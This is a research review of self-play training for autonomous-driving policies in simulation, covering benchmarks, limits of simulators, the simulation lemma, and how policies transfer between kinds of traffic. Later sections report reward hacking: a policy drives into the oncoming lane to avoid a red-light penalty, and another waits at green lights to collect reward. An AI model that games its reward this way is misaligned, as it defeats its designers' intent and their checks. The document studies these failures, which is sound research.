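Training also uses domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's settings so that the policy does not depend on any one of them. Vehicles differ in size, acceleration limits and response to the controls. Traffic lights change at random intervals, and in a fifth of episodes they are all off. Up to 5% of road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. The training data excludes these impaired drivers' own experience, so the policy learns to avoid them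 rather than to drive like them.

Some settings are deliberately unrealistic. For example, red lights last at most 10 seconds, because a policy that discounts later rewards might learn to run longer ones. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that the trained policy still waited at longer red lights in benchmarks.

A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. It costs less than $8,000 at the stated rate of less than $5 per million kilometres. The amount of experience seems to matter. In one test, a blocked road forced several lanes of copies of the policy to merge into one. After 100 million steps of experience, the copies left their lanes and crashed. After 1 billion, they avoided collisions but rarely merged across several lanes. Every copy got through reliably only after 100 billion steps.

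### What Gigaflow's results measure

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested a single policy on three outside benchmarks without training it on any of them. It beat earlier systems that their developers had trained or designed for each one:

| Benchmark | What moves the other road users | Gigaflow | Best earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | CARLA's own rules and scripted events | 94.7 | 88.3 |
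| nuPlan | IDM for cars, log replay for pedestrians | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | IDM for cars, along recorded paths | 99.2 | at most 94.3 |

The researchers devised the Waymax score themselves, combining distance driven with avoidance of collisions and road departures. These results are good evidence that the policy did not just memorise its training maps or depend on its own copies. They are weaker evidence about human traffic, because in nuPlan and Waymax the recordings supply starting positions and some of the paths, while the IDM decides how nearby cars speed up and brake. The abstract nevertheless describes the policy as driving "amidst human drivers".

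The researchers also classified the collisions by cause. In nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. They attribute nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to replayed pedestrians who walked into the car, and two to other road users running red lights. In Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and they consider only five avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the rest involved IDM cars that left the policy no way to avoid a collision, or scenes that began with a collision under way.

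The best-known figure is more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents, meaning collisions or departures from the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues measured this inside Gigaflow, among copies of the same policy, under easier conditions than in training. They set every copy to drive cautiously, removed the random disturbances to vehicle movement, and had the copies make decisions 15 times a second instead of about three. They also limited each simulated world to 50 vehicles, all roughly the size of cars, and made each vehicle appear slightly larger to the others.

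For comparison, "Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play" cites an American average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres, and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in a study of San Francisco. But those drivers shared the road with distracted people, cyclists and pedestrians, whereas every car in the Gigaflow test had learned the same habits and had the same reasons to be careful. The Waymax results show how much the surroundings matter. There were 187 collisions in 44,097 eight-second scenarios, or one every half hour of simulated driving. Counting only the five avoidable collisions, the rate was one every 20 hours. Short scenes full of interactions are harder than ordinary driving, so these rates are not directly comparable, but they make it difficult to treat Gigaflow's 3 million kilometres as a prediction for real roads.

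Cusumano-Towner and colleagues state that they did all their work on the policy in simulation and that claims about the physical world would require further techniques. *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on roads. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this divergence with as little as 30 minutes of recorded driving.

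### From object lists to camera images

Gigaflow's policy receives an exact list of nearby objects, which no real car has. An end-to-end policy instead turns camera images directly into a planned path. Training one by self-play takes an especially large amount of computation, because each copy of the policy needs its own camera view and a much larger neural network to process it.

Rowe and colleagues divide the problem into three stages. They first train a small teacher policy on object lists, using their own version of Gigaflow's method and 25 billion steps of experience. A camera-based student then learns from the teacher in Gigapixel, a simulator that draws vehicles as plain boxes, lanes as strips and traffic lights as small spheres. The student controls all the vehicles, while pedestrians and cyclists replay recorded movements. From each situation the student reaches, a parallel simulation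 runs the teacher forward, and the student learns to match the teacher's path. This method combines DAgger with self-play. In a test with a smaller network, it needed about 3,000 times fewer steps to reach the same driving score as reinforcement learning directly from images.

In the last stage, the student learns to interpret real photographs. The researchers pair each recorded camera image with Gigapixel's drawing of the same scene and train the vision part of the network to produce the same internal signals for both, while keeping the part that plans the path fixed. Without the training term that matches these signals, the score on HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator built from recordings of real streets, fell from 33.2 to 18.5.

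The same benchmark gives the clearest comparison between copying and closed-loop training. With one type of planner, plain copying in Gigapixel scored 18.6, DAgger with a single learning vehicle scored 30.1, and the self-play version scored 33.2. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the student on situations that its own mistakes led to, and a smaller part came from having it control the other vehicles too.

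A stronger planner trained by this method scored 38.5 overall, against 35.7 for the same planner trained on human driving. But in the most extreme scenarios it scored only 21.6, against 32.5 for the human-trained planner. Rowe and colleagues say that the human-trained planner tended to drive fast enough to escape cars that were trying to hit it, whereas theirs gave way and got stuck. Their planner's collisions were slower, averaging 1.95 m/s rather than 5.27 m/s.

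The researchers acknowledge that a world of boxes contains no debris, strange obstacles, bad weather or difficult light. The teacher also has information about objects that the student's cameras cannot see, so it may react to a hidden pedestrian in a way the student cannot learn. The researchers' tests on "real-world" data used recorded images and reconstructed scenes, not a moving car.

### DriveZero

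DriveZero, from the electric-car maker Xiaomi EV, trains a camera-based policy differently. Its teacher, DriveRL, also receives object lists and learns by PPO, starting from about 920,000 recorded nuPlan scenes. In its standard form, only the ego vehicle learns, surrounded by IDM cars and replayed traffic. A collision or other serious failure ends the run. Otherwise, the reward at each step is the product of six scores for safety, rule-following and comfort, so a zero on any score makes that step's reward zero.

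The camera-based student trains on recorded images rather than in a simulator. It learns to output the path that DriveRL would have taken from the same position. This takes little compute, but because the student is learning by copying, covariate shift can return. Adding 237,000 of the off-course scenes that Tian and colleagues generated raised the student's HUGSIM score from 39.4 to 46.6, as one would expect if drifting off course had been part of the problem.

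He, Hu and colleagues emphasise that the student uses no human paths as training targets, but its teacher's paths are not obviously better to copy. In a controlled comparison on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short plans made from real images, training on human paths gave 93.9 points and training on paths from the teacher, DriveRL, gave 93.6. Training on the teacher's paths gave a higher score, 94.4, only when the researchers added paths to destinations that the recorded driver had not chosen, which a recording cannot supply.

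The largest version scored 95.3 on NAVSIM, above the human drivers' 94.8. Its lead came from making more progress along the route, where it scored 92.5 against their 87.5. The higher overall score does not mean it was safer than they were, because it scored 99.2 for avoiding collisions and they scored a perfect 100.

### What commercial developers have published

Xiaomi's research has the most direct link to real traffic. He, Hu and colleagues report that DriveRL has driven a small fleet of vehicles, including on a crowded city street. The cars used the policy that works from object lists, not the camera-based student. Separate software detected the surrounding vehicles, mapped the lanes and supplied the route.

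For the fleet, the team trained DriveRL on Xiaomi's own driving logs. The logs supplied scenes and destinations, but the policy did not learn by copying the recorded driving. Recorded errors from the cars' perception software made the inputs more realistic. The team also used self-play to make the policy's interactions more natural. Self-play had made little difference on nuPlan, which the team attributes to the benchmark's use of IDM cars. A video of the deployment shows that the policy can run on a real car, but the team gives no distance driven, number of human interventions or incident rate to show how safely it drives.

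Waymo also combines simulated training with real driving, but it reports its simulated miles as a single total. Readers can't tell from that total how many miles were used to train the software and how many to test it, or how often the simulated road users were replayed, rule-based or learned.

The truck developer PlusAI (2026) describes training its SuperDrive system by self-play "anchored in real miles", which could mean using recorded scenes, imitating human driving or testing on roads. SuperDrive's planner proposes several paths, and a layer outside the learned policy, called Guardrails, checks them for collisions and violations of other basic constraints before the truck follows one.

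## Why is a policy limited by its simulated world, and why is the limit hard to see from inside?

Closed-loop training adjusts a driving policy based on what happens in simulation, so the policy can come to depend on the simulator's mistakes. The argument that this is a serious limit has four steps. A policy gets no practice in situations that the simulator never produces. Training favours whatever earns reward, even when the reward comes from an error in the simulated traffic. Several driving conventions can earn full reward, but only some suit human drivers. A test in the same simulator has the same errors as the training. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others, and all have exceptions.

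### Situations that never come up

A policy trained among MOBIL drivers, who never cut in tightly, doesn't learn what reward it would get for braking or swerving in response to a tight cut-in. If a real driver cuts in tightly, the network still produces an action, but it is extrapolating from other situations.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by moving policies between cities in simulation. A policy trained to copy human drivers in Boston reached its destination in only 42% of nine-second scenarios in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, and drove off the road in 36%. Mirroring the Singapore map so that traffic kept right raised the success rate to just 44%. The researchers therefore blame deeper differences, such as junction layout and lane width. Further training by self-play in Boston helped somewhat,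 but self-play on the Singapore map raised success to over 90% and cut departures from the road to 0.9%.

But the policy improved this much with only a map, the speed limits and the traffic density, and no recordings of Singapore's drivers. Most of what it lacked was therefore experience of the roads, which a developer can easily supply. The test could not measure how well the policy would cope with the people of Singapore, because the policy controlled every moving vehicle. Wang and colleagues say that local driving culture is hard to capture from a map.

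Policies can handle some situations they never met in training. Gigaflow's policy waited at red lights that lasted longer than any in its training, and *SPACeR* cites Gigaflow as evidence that large-scale self-play can produce robust driving. But training never corrects a policy's response to a situation the simulator leaves out, so developers have to find another way to check whether that response is good.

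### Errors that earn reward

Other situations do come up in simulated traffic but turn out differently in reality. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that developers usually fit a learned simulator to be accurate on average, while a policy's real performance depends on the particular situations its actions lead to. A simulator could be 99% accurate and still be wrong about one crucial event, which a policy can learn to cause repeatedly.

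Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Simulation*, found an error of this kind in TrafficBots V1.5, a learned traffic model. When the model controlled every car in a scene, the ego vehicle and the car behind it both drove through a junction. When the researchers instead made the ego vehicle follow its recorded path, it stopped as the light turned yellow, and the simulated car behind failed to react and hit it. A policy trained in this traffic would lose reward for stopping at yellow lights and could learn not to stop. The researchers suggest that a model that normally controls everyone becomes biased towards futures that work out well for all, and responds poorly to a car it doesn't control.

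An invented example shows how much such an error can matter. Suppose the ego vehicle gains 4 points for the time it saves by pushing into a gap instead of waiting, and loses 1,000 points for a collision. For simplicity, assume that a collision follows whenever the other driver fails to yield.

| | Failures to yield per 1,000 merges | Time saved per merge | Average collision cost | Average result |
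|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drivers | 1 | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| Real drivers | 30 | 4 | 30 | −26 |

Pushing in is worthwhile as long as fewer than 4 drivers in 1,000 fail to yield. A policy trained in this simulator therefore learns to push in, although waiting would be better on real roads.

Running more simulations doesn't correct the error. After 1,000 simulated merges, the developer would estimate the average result at about 3 points, give or take 2. After a million, the margin of error shrinks to about 0.06 points, but the estimate is still 29 points too high.

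Choosing the best-scoring behaviour makes matters worse, even if the simulator has no overall bias. Suppose ten ways of merging are equally good in reality, and the simulator's score for each is off by a random amount, drawn from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score will then be nearly 8 points too high on average. With a hundred options, it will be about 12.5 points too high, because a wider search is more likely to include a large error in some option's favour.

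In traffic, a policy can exploit a simulator's error only if the error earns reward and the policy can reach it, so Dann and colleagues go too far when they say that powerful optimisers "inevitably" exploit small inaccuracies. Some errors make the policy too cautious instead. If simulated drivers yielded less often than real ones, the policy would wait needlessly, which wastes time but doesn't cause this kind of crash. Exploitation does occur in practice, however. Sisask and colleagues traced part of their self-play policies' poor benchmark results to reward hacking at traffic lights.

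### Conventions that suit only the copies

A simulator can model roads and vehicles perfectly and still produce a policy that doesn't fit in with people. Drivers rely on conventions, which the philosopher David Lewis analysed in 1969 as regularities that solve a coordination problem and sustain themselves once everybody follows them. For example, keeping to the right lets drivers avoid each other without knowing where the others are going, as *ConventionPlay* (2026) notes. Keeping to the left works equally well, so rewarding a policy for arriving without a collision doesn't determine which side it learns to use.

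*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) demonstrates this limit in a simple traffic game. Ten simulated drivers moved around a grid, earning 1 point for each destination they reached and losing 5 for hitting one another. The researchers ran the training 20 times from scratch. In some runs the drivers learned to keep left, and in others to keep right. The researchers then placed a driver from one run among nine from another. Drivers scored well among others with the same convention and worse among those with the opposite one.

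The results of such pairings form a cross-play matrix, in which the entry in row i and column j is the reward that policy i earns when it drives with policy j. The diagonal shows only how well each policy drives with copies of itself, so incompatible conventions have to be detected from low scores elsewhere in the matrix.

Self-play avoids this problem in two-player games such as Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Lerer and Peysakhovich explain that if self-play fully converges in such a game, no opponent can exploit the resulting strategy, even by playing in an unfamiliar style. This guarantee doesn't extend to driving, because both drivers do better when they coordinate.

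The number of possible conventions grows quickly with the number of choices. In another of their experiments, a speaker had to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach, using any of 20 symbols. If each landmark gets its own symbol, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible codes, all equally good as long as the speaker and listener use the same one. Traffic has many small customs about who goes first, and ten independent customs with two options each would give 1,024 combinations.

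Results from more realistic simulators support this. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* describes a policy trained by self-play with only a reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. It collided in 1.0% of scenarios when driving among copies of itself and in 2.7% among replayed human traffic, including 2.1% in which it was at fault. The policy's unfamiliarity with human conventions can't explain the whole increase, because replayed cars never react and a real driver might have braked. Wang and colleagues trained a similar policy from scratch on the Singapore map. It reached its destination 99% of the time, but its realism score levelled off at 0.65 to 0.70, compared with about 0.76 for policies first trained to copy people.

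Copying people first seems to keep separate training runs from learning different conventions. Wang and colleagues trained five policies that started from human driving and were penalized for straying too far from it, then tested all 25 pairings. At one typical stage of training, success averaged 92.7% whether a policy drove with copies of itself or with policies from other runs. This shows that the five shared a convention, but not that it was Singapore's, because the human driving they started from came from Boston. The policies also succeeded less often among replayed cars. The researchers attribute this to merging and yielding habits that depend on the other driver responding.

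### Tests that repeat the errors

Testing a policy in new simulated scenarios can reveal that it has memorised its training routes, but not an error that the new scenarios share with the old ones. Similarly, a carpenter who cuts and checks a shelf with the same faulty tape measure won't find the mistake. In the merging example, the developer might test the policy on 10,000 merges that it has never seen, with new roads, speeds and starting positions. If the same driver model controls the traffic, the policy will collide about once in every 1,000 merges and average 3 points, as it did in training.

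Using a different simulator helps only if its errors are different. If a second driver model failed to yield twice in 1,000 merges, its failure rate would differ from the first model's by a factor of two, but pushing in would still earn 2 points on average. Simulators often share a source of error, such as an archive of recordings or the IDM, which two of Gigaflow's three outside benchmarks used.

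The same difficulty arises when researchers use models of people as test partners. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly test with models that copy human play, because tests with people are costly. If such a model learned from the same recordings as the simulated traffic, anything missing from the recordings is also missing from the test.

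A small amount of real data can be more useful than a huge amount of simulation. If 30 real drivers in 1,000 fail to yield, there is a 95% chance of meeting at least one in the first 100 merges, and a safety driver could take over before a collision. So few merges are enough here because the error is so large. If the real rate were 5 in 1,000, pushing in would lose an average of 1 point, and distinguishing that rate reliably from the break-even rate of 4 would take tens of thousands of merges.

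Tests in the training simulator are still useful for finding programming mistakes, memorised routes and obviously bad driving. A policy that crashes often in the world it trained in is unlikely to be ready for a road. A low crash rate there is much weaker evidence that the policy is ready.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma limits how far a simulated score can be from the real one. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published the original version in 2002. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the form used here, with a proof, for rewards between 0 and 1. The version below allows rewards between 0 and R.

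Let V(s) be the value of a policy from situation s in the real world, meaning the total reward it can expect when each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. Let V̂(s) be the same policy's value in the simulator. The two worlds give the same rewards but differ in what happens next, with probabilities P in reality and P̂ in the simulator. Adding up the absolute differences between P and P̂ over all possible outcomes gives at most ε in any situation. If a real van brakes 60% of the time and a simulated one 60.05%, with the simulated van closing the gap that much less often, the two differences of 0.0005 add up to ε = 0.001. The lemma states that

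|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ γεR / (2(1 − γ)²).

The proof starts from the fact that a value is the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next situation, s′:

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′), and V̂(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′) V̂(s′).

Subtracting one from the other cancels the immediate reward. Adding and subtracting γ Σ P̂(s′) V(s′) then splits the difference into two parts:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′) − P̂(s′)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)].

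The left-hand part is the error from one wrong step. Every value lies between 0 and R/(1 − γ). Because P and P̂ both add up to 1, subtracting the midpoint, R/(2(1 − γ)), from every V(s′) does not change the sum. The shifted values are at most R/(2(1 − γ)) in size, so this part is at most γεR/(2(1 − γ)).

The right-hand part is the error carried over from later steps. If D is the largest gap between real and simulated value in any situation, this part is at most γD. Therefore D ≤ γεR/(2(1 − γ)) + γD, and solving for D gives the lemma.

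With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the bound is about 5R, out of a possible total of 100R. That 5% margin is far too loose for rare crashes. Lobel and Parr construct a worst case with two worlds. The policy earns the full reward forever in one, but in the other it has a probability of ε/2 at each step of entering a state where it never earns reward again, much like a crash that ends the drive. At ten steps per second, a simulator could therefore be accurate to within ε = 0.001 at every step and still miss a crash about once every 200 seconds.

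At 40 km/h, the American average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres equals one crash in roughly 750 million steps. Ruling out hidden crashes even at that rate would require ε to be below about three billionths. No archive of recordings could confirm that a simulation models people's behaviour that accurately.

Lobel and Parr also prove the tightest possible bound, R/(1 − γ) − R/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2)). In this example, it only reduces the limit from about 5R to 4.7R. At Gigaflow's discount of 0.999 per step, the same ε gives a limit of 500R from the original lemma and 333R from the tight bound, out of a possible 1,000R.

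Training adds a further loss because it picks the policy that scores best in the simulator. Lobel and Parr show that this policy can fall short of the truly best one by up to twice the bound, since the simulator's estimate may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the better one. In the merging example, the estimate is 29 points too high for pushing in and correct for waiting, and the resulting loss is 26 points.

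These limits describe the worst case, so actual errors may be far smaller. Another version of the lemma, in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023), averages the error over the situations that the policy visits in the simulator, so errors in situations it never visits do not count. But both versions require comparing simulated outcomes with real ones, so a developer cannot estimate ε from simulated miles alone, however many they run.

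### What recordings of human traffic cannot settle

Recorded traffic is the obvious source for that comparison, but a simulator has to predict how people would respond if the ego vehicle did something other than what was recorded. Rahmani and colleagues call this "counterfactual validity under intervention" and list it among the requirements that earlier surveys of traffic simulation neglected.

*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same difficulty in retail. When a shop sells out, its owner learns that customers wanted everything in stock, but not whether they would have bought more. If demand changes only above the amount stocked, the sales records won't show it, however often the owner uses them to update a simulator. The owner has to order more stock to detect the change.

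People may also treat driverless cars differently from cars with human drivers. One driver might push in ahead of a driverless taxi because she trusts it to brake, while another might hang back because she can't make eye contact with a driver. Even if a recording correctly shows that only 1 driver in 1,000 fails to yield when a human pushes in, 30 in 1,000 could fail to yield when a driverless car does.

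Only observations of driverless cars in traffic can show which of these reactions are common. A company with a driverless fleet can collect them, but its records cover only what its cars already do. If the cars never push into tight gaps, the records don't show how people would respond. Testing such a move is also riskier than ordering too much stock, because it exposes other drivers to a risk they haven't agreed to.

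### When an inexact simulator is good enough

A simulator doesn't have to be an exact copy of the world. Dann and colleagues give the example of a room with a television showing static. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the scene badly, but it can still be perfect for making decisions if the static doesn't affect any reward. A traffic simulator can likewise ignore the colour of the van. They require the simulator to give the right value for every policy a developer might consider. Getting only the best policy's value right is much less useful, because the simulator may still be wrong about all the others. So even if a simulator correctly predicts the crash rate of today's software, a developer can't assume that it will do so after the next update.

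Safe margins can make a policy less sensitive to the simulator's errors. Suppose the ego vehicle in the merging example starts to move over but pulls back if the van hasn't slowed. This saves 3 points instead of 4 and avoids 95% of the collisions that would otherwise happen when the van doesn't yield.

| Way of merging | Average in simulation | Average on real roads |
|---|---|---|
| Push in regardless | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4 − 30 = −26 |
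| Pull back if the van doesn't slow | 3 − 0.05 = 2.95 | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 |

The simulator is still wrong about real drivers by a factor of 30, but the careful merge is worthwhile both in simulation and on real roads. However, reinforcement learning in this simulator would discard the safety margin, because pushing in without it scores 0.05 points more. Developers may have to impose the margin themselves, through a separate safety check or a heavier collision penalty. If the penalty in training were 2,000 points, pushing in would score 2 points in simulation and the careful merge 2.9, so the policy would learn the careful merge even though the simulated drivers were no more realistic.

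Caution creates its own problems, as Rowe and colleagues found when their planner gave way to aggressive cars and got stuck. A margin also depends on assumptions about other people. The ego vehicle can pull back only if the driver behind hasn't already moved up to fill the space it left.

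## What do policies learn from flaws in simulated traffic?

When a driving policy fails in a new simulator, it may have learned to exploit a flaw in the old one. Or the developers may never have rewarded the behaviour that the new simulator checks, or the policy may be unfamiliar with the new traffic. Developers can often fix a flaw or add a reward quickly, but unfamiliarity with the traffic calls for more varied traffic in training.

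A policy can exploit a bad reward or a badly built environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes between reward hacking that follows the scoring rules but defeats their purpose and reward hacking that uses a glitch or omission in the environment to bypass the task. It adds that the boundary is fuzzy because rewards and environments define a task together.

Researchers have studied these failures by moving policies between simulators or between kinds of simulated traffic. None of the experiments below tested a policy on a real road.

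### A self-play policy for Tartu

Sisask and colleagues eventually want to run a self-play policy on a real car in Tartu, Estonia, so they trained it on a detailed map of the city with 436 kilometres of lanes. Each training episode took place in a 200-metre square with 32 vehicles, most of them moving copies of the policy. Up to 48 more stood at the roadside, and pedestrians crossed on fixed paths. As in Gigaflow, each copy received its own random reward weights.

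The researchers trained two neural networks, each about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, for eight to ten days on a single graphics processor. The simpler and faster network, called Deep Sets, gained 630 years of driving experience in that time, and a transformer gained 57. Both then drove three sets of routes in CARLA with their reward weights set to the highest values used in training:

| CARLA routes | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
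|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 | 18 | 23 | 92 |

CARLA calculates this driving score by multiplying the share of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. On the first set, the transformer completed 84% of each route on average, but its infraction factor averaged only 0.41. Most of its infractions were red-light and stop-sign violations, and crashes with other road users contributed little to the low factor. Across all three sets, the transformer had 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian, which Sisask and colleagues consider broadly similar to Gigaflow's record.

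Some of the gap to Gigaflow comes from unfamiliar roads. Gigaflow trained on distorted versions of CARLA's own maps, while the Tartu policies had not trained on those roads and sometimes stopped halfway through a tight turn they had room to complete. Unfamiliar vehicle physics had an even larger effect at first, when early versions steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress. The researchers fixed this by randomly varying how strongly each training vehicle responded to steering and acceleration, without giving the policy those values.

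### Red lights and stop signs

To find out why the transformer ran so many red lights, the researchers watched recordings of 110 violations. In about 84% of them, the vehicle had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. The Tartu simulator, where the policy was trained, allows this because it penalises a vehicle only for touching the line during red. CARLA also counts a violation if the vehicle has passed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

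The other 16%, or about 18 violations, were reward hacking. The training simulator represents a red light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, but not across the oncoming lane. The policy had learned to avoid the penalty by moving into the oncoming lane and driving round the end of the line. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red.

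It is unclear why Gigaflow's policy did not do the same. As far as Sisask and colleagues can tell, its simulator handled traffic lights very similarly, yet the policy committed almost no red-light violations in CARLA. Evidently, a policy can fail to find a loophole during training, or find it and later stop using it.

The stop-sign violations had a different cause. The map of Tartu marks stop signs and yield signs with the same kind of line. Yield signs are much more common in the city, so the researchers treated every line as a yield line and did not penalise vehicles for crossing one. They then reviewed 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA:

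| What happened | Share of violations |
|---|---|
| There was no other vehicle, or none that the policy needed to interact with | 62% |
| The policy stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign | 24% |
| The policy did not stop and created a dangerous situation | 14% |

A missing reward explains the first two rows well. The policy didn't stop at empty junctions because nothing in training had taught it to. The dangerous cases are harder to explain this way, because training did penalise collisions. The policy may have acted as if the other driver would brake, because copies of itself usually do.

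### Rewards for waiting and for not moving

Traffic lights also led to reward hacking in Roach, an older and widely used reinforcement-learning planner for CARLA. When Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained Roach, as reported in *CaRL*, it sometimes learned to wait at green lights. Roach's reward function rewards the car at every step for driving at a desired speed. That speed is zero at a red light, so a stopped car earns the reward. CARLA's lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly. If a light were red for 30 seconds and green for 5, a car that waited through the green would miss 5 seconds of this reward and then collect it for 30 seconds with no risk of a crash.

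In many training runs, the policy eventually stopped doing this, but the final policy still slowed down as it approached a green light. Jaeger and colleagues presume that it did so to catch the next red light. In one recorded example, the car slowed from 4 to 3 m/s before a green light and sped up to 5 m/s after it.

The problem required both the reward and the timing of the lights. A reward for matching a sensible speed looks harmless, and a policy gains by exploiting it only when red lights last much longer than green ones.

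The team's own planner, CaRL, uses a reward with a fixed total:

reward at each step = (percentage of the route completed in that step) × (penalty factors) − T

The penalty factors equal 1 when the car obeys softer rules, such as the speed limit, and fall below 1 when it breaks them. A major infraction, such as a collision, ends the episode. T is 1 if the episode ends with a collision or a red-light violation, and 0 otherwise. A car that crashes halfway along a route therefore loses 1 point and the chance to earn the remaining 50. Waiting at a green light earns nothing, because the car can earn only 100 points on a route, however long it takes.

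The older reward also encouraged the car to stand still, because it earned rewards for its position and direction even when it wasn't moving. When Jaeger and colleagues updated the policy on batches of 1,024 examples instead of 256, Roach's score fell from 34 to 2 because the car hardly moved on many routes. With the new reward, the same change raised the score from 21 to 38.

Flaws in simulated traffic can even hide a missing reward. Jaeger and colleagues discuss an earlier policy by Lu and colleagues that was penalised for collisions and for leaving the road, but had no reward for making progress. Under those rewards, never moving would have been optimal if the other cars had reacted to the policy's car. The policy learned to drive partly because it also copied human drivers, and partly because it trained in log replay, where other cars run into anything in their way, so standing still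 could lead to a collision penalty.

### Who gives way?

Sisask and colleagues also tested whether their transformer had learned to respect priority. In each of 63 scenarios on the map of Tartu, one vehicle approached a junction or roundabout on the main road while another approached from a side road with a stop line. They would have collided if both had kept a constant speed. The policy controlled both vehicles, and they never crashed. But the vehicle on the side road, which was supposed to give way, did so in only 41% of the scenarios. In the other 59%, the vehicle on the main road gave way.

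That is close to what we would expect if priority played no role. The researchers then hid the stop lines from the policy and repeated the test, and the order changed in just one scenario. The copies had found a way to avoid each other without the signs. A human driver on the main road normally expects the car at the line to wait, so the same behaviour could be dangerous in Tartu even though it caused no collisions in the test.

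The results with pedestrians were also mixed. When a pedestrian stood waiting at a crossing, the policy stopped for her in 39% of 64 scenarios. When she was already walking across, it stopped in 14%, cut across in front of her in 15%, and passed behind her in 71%. Sisask and colleagues count passing behind as yielding, but it is safe only if she keeps walking. The pedestrians in training always did, because they followed fixed paths. A real pedestrian who hesitated or turned back could end up in the car's way. The researchers did not test this risk, so it is plausible but unconfirmed.

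The paper's conclusion lists excessive reliance on other vehicles' cooperation among the likely reasons for the gap to Gigaflow. Several of the recorded failures fit this explanation. In CARLA, the policy sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was approaching. Both braked in time, but neither then made room, so the policy stayed stuck. Three of its 15 collisions with vehicles happened in the oncoming lane during such a manoeuvre, and five were side-swipes.

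A test in Waymax, with IDM cars around the ego vehicle, gives weaker support. The transformer scored 96.4 there, against 99.2 for Gigaflow. The researchers examined 56 failures. In 11% of them, the policy moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it. The policy may have relied on the other driver to make room, but an IDM car responds only to vehicles in its own lane, so the traffic model also contributed to these collisions. Another 20% of the failures began with a vehicle appearing inside the ego vehicle or directly in front of it, which no driving policy could have prevented.

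Training records show that safety depended on both drivers. Drivers with a collision weight below 0.1, who have little incentive to avoid crashes, were involved in 49% of collisions, though only about 19% of pairs would include one if weights were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other driver's weight made little difference, so even a copy with a strong incentive to avoid crashes could apparently do little about a careless one. These records don't isolate the effect of cooperation, which would require putting one policy among several kinds of drivers and keeping everything else the same.

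### One policy in several kinds of traffic

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues ran that experiment in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026). They trained a policy by self-play in PufferDrive, rewarding it only for reaching a destination, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They then tested it in 1,000 recorded scenes with many interactions, such as merges and unprotected turns, and varied what controlled the other cars.

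For comparison, they also ran PDM, a rule-based planner that generates 15 candidate plans with the IDM and chooses the best, and SMART, which can drive the ego vehicle as well as the surrounding traffic. The table shows how often each was at fault in a collision:

| Controls the ego vehicle | Among copies of the self-play policy | Among IDM cars | Among SMART cars | In log replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
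| Self-play policy | 0.5% | 4.0% | 4.6% | 21.2% |
| PDM | 0.9% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| SMART | 3.5% | 14.3% | 4.3% | 8.7% |

The self-play policy caused eight or nine times as many collisions among IDM or SMART cars as among its own copies. PDM did not train with any of these drivers, and its collision rate rose much less. This suggests that most of the self-play policy's extra collisions came from its training, not from IDM and SMART traffic being more dangerous for everyone. The comparison is imperfect because PDM cannot change lanes and reached its destination in fewer than a third of the scenes. The self-play policy reached it in 80% or more among cars that react, so it attempted many manoeuvres that PDM avoided.

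The log-replay result is weaker evidence about human traffic than its size suggests, because replayed cars never brake for the ego vehicle. Log-replay tests therefore penalize a policy for relying on any cooperation, including the kind people routinely give each other.

Distelzweig and colleagues tested their self-play policy in three more kinds of traffic, which they built from a second self-play policy with different reward weights. The original policy caused collisions in 0.9% of scenes among aggressive cars, 3.4% among normal ones and 5.9% among cautious ones. If the main problem were that it had learned to rely on other drivers giving way, it would probably have caused the most collisions among aggressive cars. The results fit better with the policy struggling with unfamiliar behavior, since hesitant drivers can be as hard to predict as pushy ones.

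SMART, which learned by copying people, had its highest collision rates among the cautious cars (15.3%) and IDM cars (14.3%), so the problem isn't limited to self-play. A policy that has learned what people usually do can fail when a rule-based car doesn't respond to its lane change.

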